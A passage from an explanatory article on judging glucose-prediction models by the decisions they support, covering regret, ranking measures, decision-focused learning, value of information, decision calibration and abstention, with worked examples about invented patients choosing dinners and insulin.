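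Suppose a low is 12 times as bad for Owen as taking tablets he doesn't need, and that the tablets have the same downside whether or not he needs them. On average they prevent half of his lows, so a rule based on his risk alone would be to take them when it is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. One afternoon he has taken far too much insulin and his risk is 30%, but the tablets would reduce it only to 25%. Their benefit is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which is less than their downside of 1, so he shouldn't rely on them and needs a larger snack or other help. Another day his glucose is drifting down after a walk, and the tablets would cut his risk from 12% to 2%. Their benefit is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2, so they are worth taking. The rule leads to the wrong choice on both days, even though both forecasts of risk are correct. Like Ruth's choice of dinner, Owen's decision needs two forecasts, one with the tablets and one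 without them.

Net benefit calculated from a log can also be too low when people act on warnings and prevent the event. A true positive is someone who acted and would otherwise have had the event, but the log records only what happened after they acted. For the same 1,000 people at a threshold of 10%, suppose that half of the 80 true positives acted on an earlier warning and stayed well. The log now contains 40 true positives and 240 false ones. The calculated net benefit falls from 0.058 to 0.013, although the model's forecasts haven't changed and its warnings helped 40 people. Chen and colleagues describe this outcome bias for hospital follow-up calls.

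The same problem probably affects the alarm experiment. In three of the four trials that Namazi and Shakeri used, the pump could suspend insulin when it predicted a low. Some of the two or more false alarms a day may have been correct warnings of lows that the pump then prevented, or that the wearer prevented by eating. If so, the models' real false-alarm rates are lower than the published ones, and the models that best predict preventable lows are underrated the most.

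A developer could measure both the risk and the benefit by silencing a random tenth of an app's alarms, at times when a low would be mild and the person is awake. The share of silenced alarms followed by a low would show how often lows happen without a warning, and comparing it with the share for audible alarms would show how much the warning helps. One person's log would be too short for this, because an alarm that sounds about three times a day, as in the trial of people aged 14 to 71, would produce about 30 silenced alarms in 100 days, perhaps four of them before a low. The developer would have to pool data from many users, which would show how much an alarm helps on average but not how much it helps Owen.

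## Choosing among several actions: direction, order, best pick and regret

Owen's alarm gives him two options, and net benefit counts how often he takes the wrong one. When there are more options, a count is not enough, because a wrong pick among four dinners can be almost as good as the best one or far worse. Researchers score predictors in these cases with five measures: effect RMSE, sign agreement, Kendall's tau, action match rate and regret. Of these, regret evaluates the choice most directly and effect RMSE least directly.

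### Five scores for one menu

Suppose Ruth can cook her usual chicken and rice, a noodle soup, the lentil stew or an omelette, and the true peaks would be 170, 160, 151 and 150 mg/dL. An effect is the change in her peak if she cooks something other than the rice. The true effects are therefore −10 for the soup, −19 for the stew and −20 for the omelette. Five invented predictors all forecast 170 for the rice but differ on the rest:

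| Predictor | Soup | Stew | Omelette | Effect RMSE | Correct signs | Tau | Ruth cooks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 171 | 172 | 173 | 19.1 | 0 of 3 | −1 | rice | 20 |
| Exaggerated | 140 | 128 | 125 | 22.8 | 3 of 3 | 1 | omelette | 0 |
| Scrambled | 146 | 158 | 164 | 12.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | soup | 10 |
| Top swapped | 161 | 149 | 152 | 1.7 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 | stew | 1 |
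| Bottom swapped | 173 | 155 | 152 | 7.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | omelette | 0 |

Effect RMSE applies the RMSE formula to the effects. Scrambled predicts effects of −24, −12 and −6, which are off by −14, +7 and +14, so its effect RMSE is √((196 + 49 + 196) ÷ 3), or 12.1. Sign agreement is the share of effects whose direction the predictor gets right. Kendall's tau covers the whole order:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

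With four dinners, tau is calculated from six pairs and ranges from −1 to 1. Action match rate is the share of occasions when the predictor picks the truly best action, so for a single evening it is either 0 or 1.

Backwards has a lower effect RMSE than Exaggerated, but it gets every direction wrong and would keep Ruth eating rice. Exaggerated overstates every effect but still leads her to the omelette. Sign agreement favors Exaggerated because it scores only the direction of each effect.

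Sign agreement, however, compares each dinner only with the rice. Scrambled correctly predicts that all three alternatives beat the rice but ranks those three in reverse order, so Ruth cooks the soup. Its tau is 0 because it orders the three pairs that include the rice correctly and the other three incorrectly.

Tau gives every pair the same weight. Top swapped and Bottom swapped each have one pair in the wrong order, so both score 0.67. Bottom swapped reverses the soup and the rice, neither of which Ruth would cook. Top swapped reverses the stew and the omelette, so it misses the best dinner and has a lower match rate than Bottom swapped, despite the same tau.

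Match rate counts the stew and the soup as equally wrong, although the stew is 1 mg/dL worse than the omelette and the soup is 10 mg/dL worse. Over many evenings, match rate and regret can therefore rank two sets of choices in opposite orders. If Ruth always cooked the stew, her match rate would be 0% and her average regret 1 mg/dL. If she cooked the omelette on seven evenings out of ten and the rice on the other three, her match rate would be 70% and her average regret 6 mg/dL.

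### The insulin experiment

Namazi and Shakeri calculated all five measures for insulin plans, using the UVA/Padova simulator. They ran 100 virtual adults for 15 days each on a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial pump system that adjusts basal insulin automatically and adds correction boluses. They trained the forecasters on 70 of the adults, used 10 to choose settings and kept 20 for testing. They tested at four points on each test adult's last day, for a total of 80 episodes. For each episode, the simulator ran the next four hours once for every plan on the menu, with the same person, glucose history, random seed and coming meals.

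The nine basal options were the current plan and the same plan multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4. The fourteen bolus options were the current plan and an extra bolus of 0 to 3 times the person's average bolus, in steps of 0.25. The simulated pump delivered each plan as written. A real Control-IQ pump would cut back basal insulin after a large extra bolus, so the experiment measures the effects of fixed plans rather than of overriding a pump that adjusts insulin itself.

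Each forecaster received the glucose history and the planned insulin. It had trained only on what the pump normally does.

On basal insulin, six of the seven models predicted the right direction in only 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, with a tau between −0.72 and −0.84. One of the six was ARIMAX, a linear model that predicts each reading from the previous ones and from recent insulin, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks. DLinear, whose forecasts don't respond to insulin, had the lowest effect RMSE, 52.1 mg/dL against 86.7 to 141.3 for the others, because predicting no effect gives a smaller error than predicting a large effect in the wrong direction. Following any of the seven led to a regret between 4.476 and 5.031, compared with 3.035 for leaving the pump's plan alone.

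Developers can check direction without a simulator because insulin is known to lower glucose and carbohydrate to raise it. *Interventional Flow Matching* (2026) adds 2 units of insulin or 50 grams of carbohydrate to the recorded plan, then measures separately whether the forecast moves in the right direction and how far it moves. This test would detect a model like Backwards but not one like Scrambled.

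The forecasters did better on boluses:

| Forecaster | Effect RMSE (mg/dL) | Sign agreement | Tau | Match rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 25.73 | 85.7% | 0.67 | 6.25% | 3.848 |
| GRU | 29.92 | 76.2% | 0.49 | 8.75% | 3.062 |
| PatchMLP | 31.07 | 76.4% | 0.44 | 30.00% | 1.882 |
| Glimmer* | 31.44 | 73.4% | 0.43 | 31.25% | 1.715 |
| DLinear | 37.01 | none | none | 6.25% | 3.904 |
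| iTransformer | 38.07 | 47.8% | −0.08 | 11.25% | 3.659 |
| AttenGluco | 38.77 | 61.7% | 0.12 | 13.75% | 1.960 |
| Current plan | | | | 3.75% | 3.904 |
| Same option every time, picked in hindsight | | | | 47.50% | 1.150 |

ARIMAX has the best effect RMSE, sign agreement and tau in the table, yet following it was hardly better than changing nothing. The likely reason is that these metrics score glucose only at four hours after the bolus, whereas the choice depends on average risk over the whole four hours. At 30, 60 and 120 minutes, ARIMAX had the direction right in only 14.5%, 11.6% and 13.3% of cases, and at 60 minutes its effect RMSE was 92 mg/dL. If a forecast shows insulin raising glucose for two hours, extra insulin looks risky even when the forecast is right about the fourth hour. Following ARIMAX meant adding no insulin in 67 of the 80 episodes. The best choice was the largest available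 bolus in 38 of them.

AttenGluco had the opposite pattern. It ordered the doses poorly at four hours, but in the first hour it had the smallest effect errors of any model that responds to insulin. Its regret was about half of ARIMAX's.

Namazi and Shakeri suggest that the reversed directions come from confounding by need, because the pump gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In the ordinary simulated records, more insulin was followed by higher glucose, with a correlation of 0.451 for basal insulin and 0.458 for boluses. When the researchers changed only the insulin, the correlations were −0.931 and −0.904. Each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with a rise of 65.5 mg/dL in the ordinary records and a fall of 11.5 mg/dL in the controlled runs. For boluses, the rise was 7.5 mg/dL and the fall was 3.3 mg/dL. The misleading slope was nearly six times as large as the true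 one for basal insulin but only about twice as large for boluses, which may be why the models did worse on basal insulin. The researchers caution that these associations don't prove a single cause.

### What a regret figure depends on

A regret of 3.848 means little without its scale. The Blood Glucose Risk Index gives a glucose value g the score

risk = 10 × f(g)², where f(g) = 1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]

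The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and close to 8 at both 70 and 180. Holding a person at 200 instead of 180 for four hours adds 3.9, roughly ARIMAX's regret, and holding them at 189 adds 1.7, roughly Glimmer*'s. The score rises faster at low glucose, where going from 70 to 60 adds 5.8. Someone who gives lows more weight than this score does would calculate different regrets from the same simulations and might prefer a different model.

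Because the risk scale is curved, a forecast that gives only one number can also misjudge risk. Suppose a dose leaves Owen at 60 half the time and at 160 the other half. A perfect forecast of his average would be 110, which has almost zero risk, but his true average risk is about 9. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that an accurate average is enough to make the best choice when the objective is linear in the predicted quantity, but generally not otherwise. All the forecasters in the insulin experiment gave single numbers.

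Regret also depends on which options are available. Namazi and Shakeri repeated the selection with basal plans capped at twice the current rate and extra boluses capped at twice the person's average. The regret of leaving the basal plan unchanged fell from 3.035 to 1.547 because the cap removed the options that beat it by the most. Among the bolus models, AttenGluco now had the lowest regret, 1.431, and Glimmer* fell to third. The intervals overlap, so the change of leader may be due to chance. Even so, a regret measured with one set of options can't be used in place of a regret measured with another.

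Match rate depends even more on the menu, because a finer menu has more near-ties. In the 38 episodes where the largest bolus was best, PatchMLP picked it in 19 and no extra insulin in 16. AttenGluco picked it in only 9, but in another 15 it picked an intermediate bolus, between 1.5 and 2.75 times the average. Over all 80 episodes, PatchMLP matched more than twice as often as AttenGluco, but their regrets were almost equal, at 1.882 and 1.960. Match rate also depends on how the menu labels actions. "Add a bolus of zero" and "keep the current plan" deliver identical insulin, but the menu lists them separately. DLinear always picked the zero bolus and matched in 6.25% of episodes, while the current plan matched in 3.75%, though both have a regret of 3.904.

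A rule that ignored the patient and gave the same option every time had lower regret than any trained model. We can tell from its match rate of 47.5% (38 of 80 episodes) that this option was the largest bolus. The best constant on the basal menu was also high, at four times the current rate, and had a regret of 0.785. Namazi and Shakeri chose these constants after seeing the test results, which gave them an advantage. They also suspect that the four-hour horizon played a part, since the score has no penalty for insulin that is still active when the four hours end. A formula they use elsewhere in the paper to estimate remaining insulin implies that, at that point, about 31% of a bolus and about two-thirds of the basal insulin delivered during the four hours have yet to act. A dose that causes a severe low in the fifth hour could therefore score as the best on the menu. The researchers say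 that this explanation needs testing and that none of the results are dosing advice.

Finally, regret depends on what information is used to pick the best choice. The simulator picks its best plan using meals the person has not eaten yet. Suppose Ruth's rice peaks at 150 mg/dL on half of evenings and 170 on the other half, for reasons nobody can foresee, and the stew always peaks at 158. Her best option is to cook the stew every time. Someone who knew the future would cook the rice on its good evenings and average 154, so Ruth's regret is 4 mg/dL even with a perfect forecast of the averages. Liu proves that regret measured this way always has a minimum, which is zero only when knowing the future wouldn't help. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) note in a survey also called *Decision-Focused Learning* that the best choice's result is the same whichever model is being tested. Differences in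 regret between models are therefore fair, but no forecaster may be able to remove part of Glimmer*'s 1.715.

### Ranking people by how much they would benefit

A clinic with 25 places on a coaching programme and 100 patients has to choose among people instead of actions. It needs a model that puts the patients who would gain most at the top. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, score such rankings by first comparing the top of the list with everyone:

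TOC(u) = average benefit among the top-ranked share u − average benefit overall

TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. The rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE) then averages it over every possible cut-off, with weights α(u):

RATE = ∫ α(u) × TOC(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

Suppose coaching would lower four people's peaks by 20, 10, 10 and 0 mg/dL, and a model ranks them in that order. The overall average is 10, and TOC is 10 for the first person alone, 5 for the first two, 3.3 for the first three and 0 for all four. With equal weights, the RATE is the average of these four TOC values, 4.6. Weighting each value by u before averaging gives 1.9, which is the Qini coefficient. This is the area under a Qini curve, which compares the total gain from treating people in ranked order with the gain from treating the same number at random. Equal weights put more emphasis on the top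 of the list, which suits a clinic with few places.

In practice researchers estimate these averages by comparing treated and untreated people, ideally in a randomised trial.

RATE depends only on the order. If coaching raised everyone's peak by 15 mg/dL more than in the example, the benefits would be 5, −5, −5 and −15, and the RATE would still be 4.6, although three of the four people should now skip coaching. RATE is also zero when everyone benefits equally, however good the model, so a RATE near zero can mean either that the model ranks people badly or that their benefits barely differ. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence of differing benefits in two large trials of blood pressure treatment, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, but strong evidence in a marketing trial.

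Medical papers often report another measure, concordance for benefit. Researchers match each treated patient with a similar untreated one and call the difference in their outcomes the observed benefit. Concordance for benefit is the probability that, of two matched pairs with different observed benefits, the pair with the greater observed benefit also has the greater predicted benefit. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a kidney disease, reports it alongside RATE.

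Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*, constructed a case in which the best possible predictor scores below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Surgery helps 74% of patients with low-grade tumours and harms 25%, a net benefit of 0.49 per patient. It helps 68% of those with high-grade tumours and harms 14%, a net benefit of 0.54. The best predictor therefore ranks high-grade patients first, but its concordance for benefit is 0.491. When one patient of each kind is drawn at random, the low-grade patient gains more from surgery 23.8% of the time and the high-grade patient 22.2%. The measure counts which patient gained more, not by how much, so it gives no extra weight to the harms that make surgery less beneficial on average for low-grade patients. Xia and colleagues also found that matching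 patients by their characteristics or by their predicted benefit can give the same model scores that differ, usually by less than 0.05 but in one case by 0.25.

None of these measures would help Ruth choose a dinner. A model could correctly rank her as someone who would gain a lot from changing her diet without predicting which change would help her most.

### Training on regret directly

If regret is the right way to score a predictor, a developer might also train the predictor to minimise it. Researchers call this decision-focused learning. In an early version, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the "smart predict-then-optimize" (SPO) loss, which is regret under another name. The difficulty is that this loss stays constant as the forecasts change, then jumps when the pick changes. Most training methods adjust a model in small steps, guided by the slope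 of the loss, and here the slope is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute, SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret and has a usable slope. With two options their formula simplifies to

SPO+ = max(0, margin − 2 × predicted advantage of the better option)

In the earlier comparison of predictors X and Y, the stew was better by 10. Predictor X predicted an advantage of 10 for the stew, so its SPO+ loss is zero despite its average error of 20. Predictor Y predicted an advantage of −2 for the stew, so its SPO+ loss is 10 + 4 = 14, and its regret is 10.

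Amad and van der Schaar's method helps most when the model has the wrong form. Their paper *DT²* (2026), on digital twins (simulated copies of a patient or another system), gives an example with an action a whose true effect is a − a³, where higher is better. A straight line fitted to data on actions from −1.5 to 1.5 slopes downwards, because the cubic term dominates at the extremes. But the only available actions are −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and the true effect rises over that range, so the line ranks them in reverse order. The method adds a smoothed version of Kendall's tau to the usual loss, and the resulting line slopes upwards and ranks all three correctly.

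They also tried it on simulated cancer treatment with five plans, from no treatment to aggressive combined therapy. Average regret fell from 59.56 to 26.96, while ordinary squared error barely changed, from 0.329 to 0.334. On eleven plans the twin had not trained on, regret fell from 95.88 to 49.27.

When the model has the right form and data are plentiful, estimating outcomes first and choosing afterwards gives lower regret than training on regret directly. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves this, and *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan, 2025) finds that it can also be true when the form is slightly wrong. Training on regret discards information, since a forecast that is badly off but leads to the right pick contributes nothing to the training.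 No model of a human body has exactly the right form, so training on regret could well help health predictors, but how much depends on how wrong the form is.

It also needs the true cost of every option, which a router can record for roads but Ruth's log can't provide for dinners. Amad and van der Schaar instead use a separate model to estimate the value of each plan from the log, and that model's mistakes can pass into the twin.

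The larger drawback is that the forecasts may fail Ruth if her goal changes. Suppose her glucose would peak at 171 mg/dL after the rice and 156 after the stew, a difference of 15. SPO+ is already zero once the predicted difference reaches 7.5, so training may stop with forecasts that favor the stew by only 8. Those forecasts lead to the right choice while Ruth cares only about her peak. If she then decides that eating rice is worth 10 mg/dL to her, she should still cook the stew, because 15 is more than 10. But the app predicts a difference of only 8, so she cooks the rice and is worse off by a net 5 mg/dL. A forecast with the correct difference would have led her to the stew in both cases.

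Forecasts trained on regret may not even resemble glucose readings. Elmachtoub and Grigas show this with two roads whose costs depend on one variable. The lines trained on regret lie far from the data but still choose the right road for every training example, because the choice depends only on where the lines cross. An app trained that way couldn't tell Ruth whether her peak would stay below 180. Adding an option can also make a forecast fail. If someone adds an action of 1.2 to Amad and van der Schaar's menu, the upward line ranks it best, but its true effect is 1.2 − 1.728 = −0.528, the worst of the four.

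Mixing the two losses limits the damage, and both papers recommend it. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work assumed a goal that never changes, and develops algorithms that keep adapting as the goal changes. It tests them on a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit). An app could adapt this way only if Ruth told it each time her goal changed.

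A developer can also keep the training unchanged and use the decision to choose which data to collect. In Liu's example, a driver chooses between a road of known cost and one whose cost varies with conditions. Measurements taken when the two costs are nearly equal improve the driver's choices far more than measurements taken when one road is obviously better. Ruth's coin tosses would therefore be more useful for the stew and the omelette than for the frozen pizza.

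## When a prediction is reliable enough to act on

Researchers calculate regret from outcomes Ruth doesn't know when she starts cooking. She has only a predicted difference between meals and some idea of how far off such predictions tend to be. Suppose her app forecasts a glucose peak of 160 mg/dL for the chicken and rice and 150 for the lentil stew. The errors of the two forecasts are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10, so the error in the predicted difference has a standard deviation of 14.1. She would enjoy the stew less, so she would switch to it only if it lowered her peak by more than 5 mg/dL.

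### Four rules for one dinner

Assume for now that the true difference follows a bell curve centred on the predicted 10, with a standard deviation of 14.1. There are four common rules for deciding whether a prediction like this justifies a change.

Under the typical-error rule, Ruth switches only if the predicted difference is larger than the typical error. The predicted difference is 10 mg/dL and the typical error is 14.1, so she cooks the rice. It would be a mistake to compare the difference with the average error of a single forecast, which is the figure a developer would publish. That error is 8 mg/dL here, so she would switch.

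Under the interval rule, she switches only if a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 14.1, or about −18 to 38, so she cooks the rice.

Under the chance rule, she switches if the stew is likely enough to have the lower peak. The chance is 76%, so she switches if her threshold is 70% but not if it is 80%.

Under the expected-gain rule, she switches if the average gain outweighs the drawbacks of switching. The average gain is 10 − 5 = 5 mg/dL, so she cooks the stew.

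| Rule | Smallest predicted difference that justifies switching (mg/dL) | Ruth cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Difference exceeds typical error | 14.1 | rice |
| 95% interval excludes zero | 27.7 | rice |
| At least a 70% chance of being right | 7.4 | stew |
| At least an 80% chance of being right | 11.9 | rice |
| Positive expected gain after costs | 5.0 | stew |

The typical-error and interval rules are chance rules with higher thresholds, 84% and 97.5%. None of the three rules takes account of the switching cost. If the app predicted a difference of 4 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 1, the interval would run from 2 to 6 and the stew would almost certainly have the lower peak. The prediction would pass all three tests, but Ruth would still lose 1 mg/dL by switching, because the switching cost is 5 mg/dL.

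### The case for following the expected value

The best-known defence of the expected-gain rule comes from health economics. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that tests of statistical significance should play no part in deciding whether a health service pays for a new treatment. According to the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, this work also rejected Bayesian error probabilities and credible intervals, which would rule out both the chance rule and the interval rule.

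A blog post, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), sets out the reasoning. The health service must choose one of the options now and cannot defer the choice. Wrongly keeping the old treatment costs patients as much as wrongly adopting the new one, if the difference between the treatments is the same size. It therefore makes no difference which treatment happens to be current practice, and the service should choose the one with the higher average net benefit. For a new treatment compared with an old one, this is

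incremental net benefit = K × (gain in health) − (extra cost)

where K is what the service will pay for one unit of health. Ruth's calculation has the same form, with a K of 1: 1 × 10 − 5 = 5.

The argument assumes a risk-neutral chooser, someone who is indifferent between a certain gain of 5 and a gamble that averages 5. If Ruth is risk-neutral, declining to switch is a decision to cook the rice. The stew would leave her worse off on about 36 of every 100 evenings like this one. Averaged over all 100 evenings, those losses come to 3.5 mg/dL per evening and the gains on the other 64 come to 8.5, so the stew is better by 5 mg/dL on average. She gives up that difference if she waits for an interval that excludes zero.

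Vickers, who helped introduce net benefit, has made the same case for health prediction models. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One gets there in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first bus, because the only alternative is to toss a coin.

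They also describe a hypothetical model that predicts high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men. At a risk threshold of 10%, using it would spare 9 men in every 100 a biopsy, after allowing for missed cancers. The comparison with biopsying everyone has a p-value of 0.058, so a clinic that insisted on statistical significance would reject the model. At a threshold of 5%, even a study of 250,000 men would probably fail to reach significance.

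### Where the argument fails

The expected-gain rule needs an expected gain, and a raw forecast may not supply one. Suppose the true differences between dinners that Ruth might cook follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10. When a noisy app predicts a difference of 10, part of that is probably error, and the best estimate shrinks towards zero:

expected true difference = 10 × 10² ÷ (10² + 14.1²) = 10 × 100 ÷ 300 = 3.3 mg/dL

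This is too small to justify switching, so Ruth should cook the rice. The expected-gain rule still holds, but she would have broken it by taking the forecast at face value.

Average glucose can mislead a user when some outcomes are much more harmful than others, because it doesn't reflect the average value of those outcomes. Owen is considering an insulin correction that would bring him to 130 mg/dL nine times in ten and to 50 the other time. His average would be an excellent 122, and he has a 90% chance of being glad he injected. But if he values the good result at 1 and the low at −12, relative to not injecting, the expected value is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so he should not inject. A rule to act whenever the chance of benefit is at least 90% would lead him to inject, and so would a forecast of average glucose.

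Risk aversion can change the best choice even when the harms are counted correctly. Ruth's stew has average gains of 8.5 and losses of 3.5, so if she minds a loss more than about 2.4 times as much as she enjoys an equal gain, she should cook the rice. That would be a cautious attitude toward dinners, because good and bad evenings largely even out over a year, unlike the outcome of a one-time choice such as surgery.

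A safe default also weakens the claim that current practice has no special standing. Ruth has eaten her rice many times, and any serious harm would probably have shown up by now, but a new option may have harms that the forecast leaves out, such as a low that comes after the four hours scored in the insulin experiment. A developer could therefore require a new option to have less than a 10% chance of doing worse than the default. The stew would fail because it has a 24% chance of a higher peak. An app can also make no recommendation, whereas a health service has to pay for one treatment or the other. The drawback of this caution is that the user misses out whenever the rejected option would have been better.

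### What it is worth to find out first

Claxton separates choosing an option now from deciding whether to gather more evidence for next time. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, illustrate this with donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial lasted only 24 weeks, so the researchers surveyed 13 experts to estimate how long the benefit lasts. The fitted estimate was 78 weeks, with a standard deviation of 47.3. In their view, whether to adopt the drug today depends on the average, however wide the spread is, but the spread does affect how much a better study would be worth.

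The expected value of perfect information is the average improvement from learning the truth before choosing, and so the most that anyone should pay for evidence. Leave the switching cost aside for a moment. If Ruth cooks the stew on the strength of the forecast, her peak is 10 mg/dL lower on average. If she knew the true difference each time, she would cook the stew only when it was better and would average 12.0, so the information is worth 2.0 mg/dL per choice. The general formula is

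value of perfect information = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

where s is the standard deviation of the difference, z is the expected gain divided by s, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area to its left. With s = 14.1 and z = 10 ÷ 14.1 = 0.71, the answer is 2.0. Including the switching cost lowers the expected gain to 5 and raises the value of information to 3.5, because the choice is now closer to a tie.

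For a single dinner, 3.5 mg/dL is hardly worth any trouble. If Ruth faces the same choice every evening for a year, and the app's uncertainty is about a lasting difference between the dinners, she needs to learn the answer only once. Perfect information is then worth a total reduction in her nightly peaks of about 730 mg/dL over the year without the switching cost (365 × 2.0), or about 1,270 with it.

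She can get most of this benefit by running the trial described earlier, with eight evenings of each dinner, which measures the difference with a standard error of 5.5 mg/dL. The same formula, adjusted for this error, gives an expected benefit of about 3.1 mg/dL on each later evening. During the trial she eats rice on eight evenings when she would otherwise have cooked the stew, which adds an expected total of 8 × 5 = 40 mg/dL. The later benefit makes up for this in about 13 evenings. The benefit is smaller if part of the uncertainty comes from chance variation between evenings, which the trial can't remove.

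*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the same approach to clinical trials. Researchers using this design keep collecting data only while the expected value of more data exceeds its cost, and they count what patients receive both during and after the trial.

Sometimes it is better to learn first even when the new option has the higher expected value. In *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016) describe cases in which a health service should offer a promising treatment only within a study, such as when adopting it commits money that the service can't recover, or when widespread use would make the necessary research impossible. Ruth would have a smaller version of this research problem if she followed her app every evening, because she would stop eating the rice and have no new data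 for comparing the two dinners. Claxton and colleagues also advise checking whether the uncertainty will resolve by itself, as when a price is about to fall.

### Decision calibration

Every calculation so far relies on the app's own account of its uncertainty. If the effect error really had a standard deviation of 30, Ruth's 76% chance would be 63%. What a user needs is decision calibration, which holds when the loss that a user expects when acting on a forecast matches the loss the user then suffers. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, who use the idea to compare weather forecasts, measure it in three steps. They let the user choose the action with the lowest expected cost under each forecast, average those expected costs, and then average the costs that the user really paid:

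cost gap = |average expected cost − average observed cost|

As before, needless tablets do Owen 1 unit of harm and a preventable low does him 9, so his threshold is 10%. His app forecasts a 2% risk on half of his evenings and 6% on the other half. In fact, lows threaten on 4% of the evenings in each half. Mina uses the same app and has the same risks, but a preventable low does her 19 units of harm, so her threshold is 5%.

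| Forecast | Owen | Expected cost | Observed cost | Mina | Expected cost | Observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | does nothing | 0.18 | 0.36 | does nothing | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 6% | does nothing | 0.54 | 0.36 | eats tablets | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.36 | | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Ordinary calibration requires lows to follow 2% of the 2% forecasts and 6% of the 6% forecasts, and the app fails on both. It is still decision-calibrated for Owen, because the errors cancel and neither changes what he does. For Mina, the cost gap is 0.20, and she would be better off never eating tablets, a policy with a cost of 0.76 an evening.

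If an app's risk forecasts were perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, they would be decision-calibrated for both of them. For forecasts of a glucose value, the usual checks are weaker. A developer might confirm that 90% intervals contain the true reading 90% of the time. Suppose Owen's interval is 70 to 160 mg/dL, and the forecast gives a 5% chance of a reading below 70 and a 5% chance of one above 160. If every reading outside the interval is a low, the interval still passes the check, but the risk of a low is 10%, twice what he was told. His expected loss from doing nothing is then 0.9 instead of 0.45.

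A forecast can have a small cost gap without being useful. An app that predicted a 4% risk every evening would have no gap for either user but would never warn them, so Raeth and Ludwig look for both a small gap and a low observed cost. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the gap, as they did for Owen. A developer can guard against this by calculating the gap separately for different situations, such as the hour after a bolus.

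### A guarantee for users the developer has never met

A developer can't calculate how much every user would lose by trusting the forecasts, because nobody knows how bad each kind of mistake would be for each person. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose one calibration score that covers all users. They call a score actionable if it limits how much any user can lose by trusting the forecasts, and testable if researchers can estimate it accurately from a modest sample.

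They measure the loss as swap regret, which is the most a user could have gained by replacing one action with another every time they chose it. In their example, a forecaster predicts a 20% chance of rain on half the days and 80% on the rest, and it rains as often as predicted. Someone who carries an umbrella when the chance is above 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days, and no replacement would improve on that. If it rained on only 40% of the days with an 80% forecast, leaving the umbrella at home on those days would be right 60% of the time instead of 40%. That is a gain of 0.2 on half of all days, so the swap regret would be 0.1.

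No score can be both actionable and testable for users who treat every forecast as exact. When every forecast in a sample is a slightly different number, choosing a separate action for each one can fit the outcomes perfectly in hindsight. Bairaktari and colleagues give a case in which the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but the measured regret stays above 1/9 however large the sample. They solve this by having the user round each forecast before acting, so that similar forecasts lead to the same action. Their score, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, limits the swap regret of every user who follows the prescribed rounding, whatever their options and preferences. They prove that researchers can estimate it with nearly the smallest possible error. The best earlier score needed about eight times as much data to halve its estimation error.

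This guarantee suits Owen better than Ruth because it applies to outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a low, and Ruth is choosing by the height of a peak. She could ask a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether the stew would cause a lower peak than the rice, but she would never observe the answer. Owen has a related problem, because the tablets he eats can prevent the low the app predicted.

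The limit also uses a scale where a user's best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. If Owen's losses run from 0 to 9, a limit of 0.05 allows him an average regret of 0.45 per decision, almost half the loss from one needless dose of tablets. The score measures whether forecasts are calibrated but not whether they are informative, so the app that always predicted 4% would do well on it.

### When to say nothing

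Abstention means giving no recommendation, or falling back on a default, when the prediction is too uncertain to act on. Evaluators usually judge it by raising the level of certainty required to give advice and plotting regret against the share of choices on which the app still gives advice.

Suppose Ruth's app compares her rice with a new dinner each evening. As in the earlier calculation, the true differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the effect error has a standard deviation of 14.1, and a new dinner must truly be better by more than 5 to be worth switching to. The app recommends the new dinner when its predicted advantage is above the bar. Otherwise it makes no recommendation and she cooks the rice.

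| Bar for the predicted advantage (mg/dL) | Evenings with a recommendation | Average net gain per recommendation | Average regret over all evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (any advantage) | 50% | −0.4 | 2.17 |
| 5 (expected gain at face value) | 39% | 0.7 | 1.70 |
| 7.4 (70% chance rule) | 33% | 1.3 | 1.55 |
| 14.1 (typical-error rule) | 21% | 3.0 | 1.36 |
| 15 (expected gain after shrinking) | 19% | 3.2 | 1.36 |
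| 27.7 (interval rule) | 5% | 6.7 | 1.61 |
| No recommendations | 0% | none | 1.98 |

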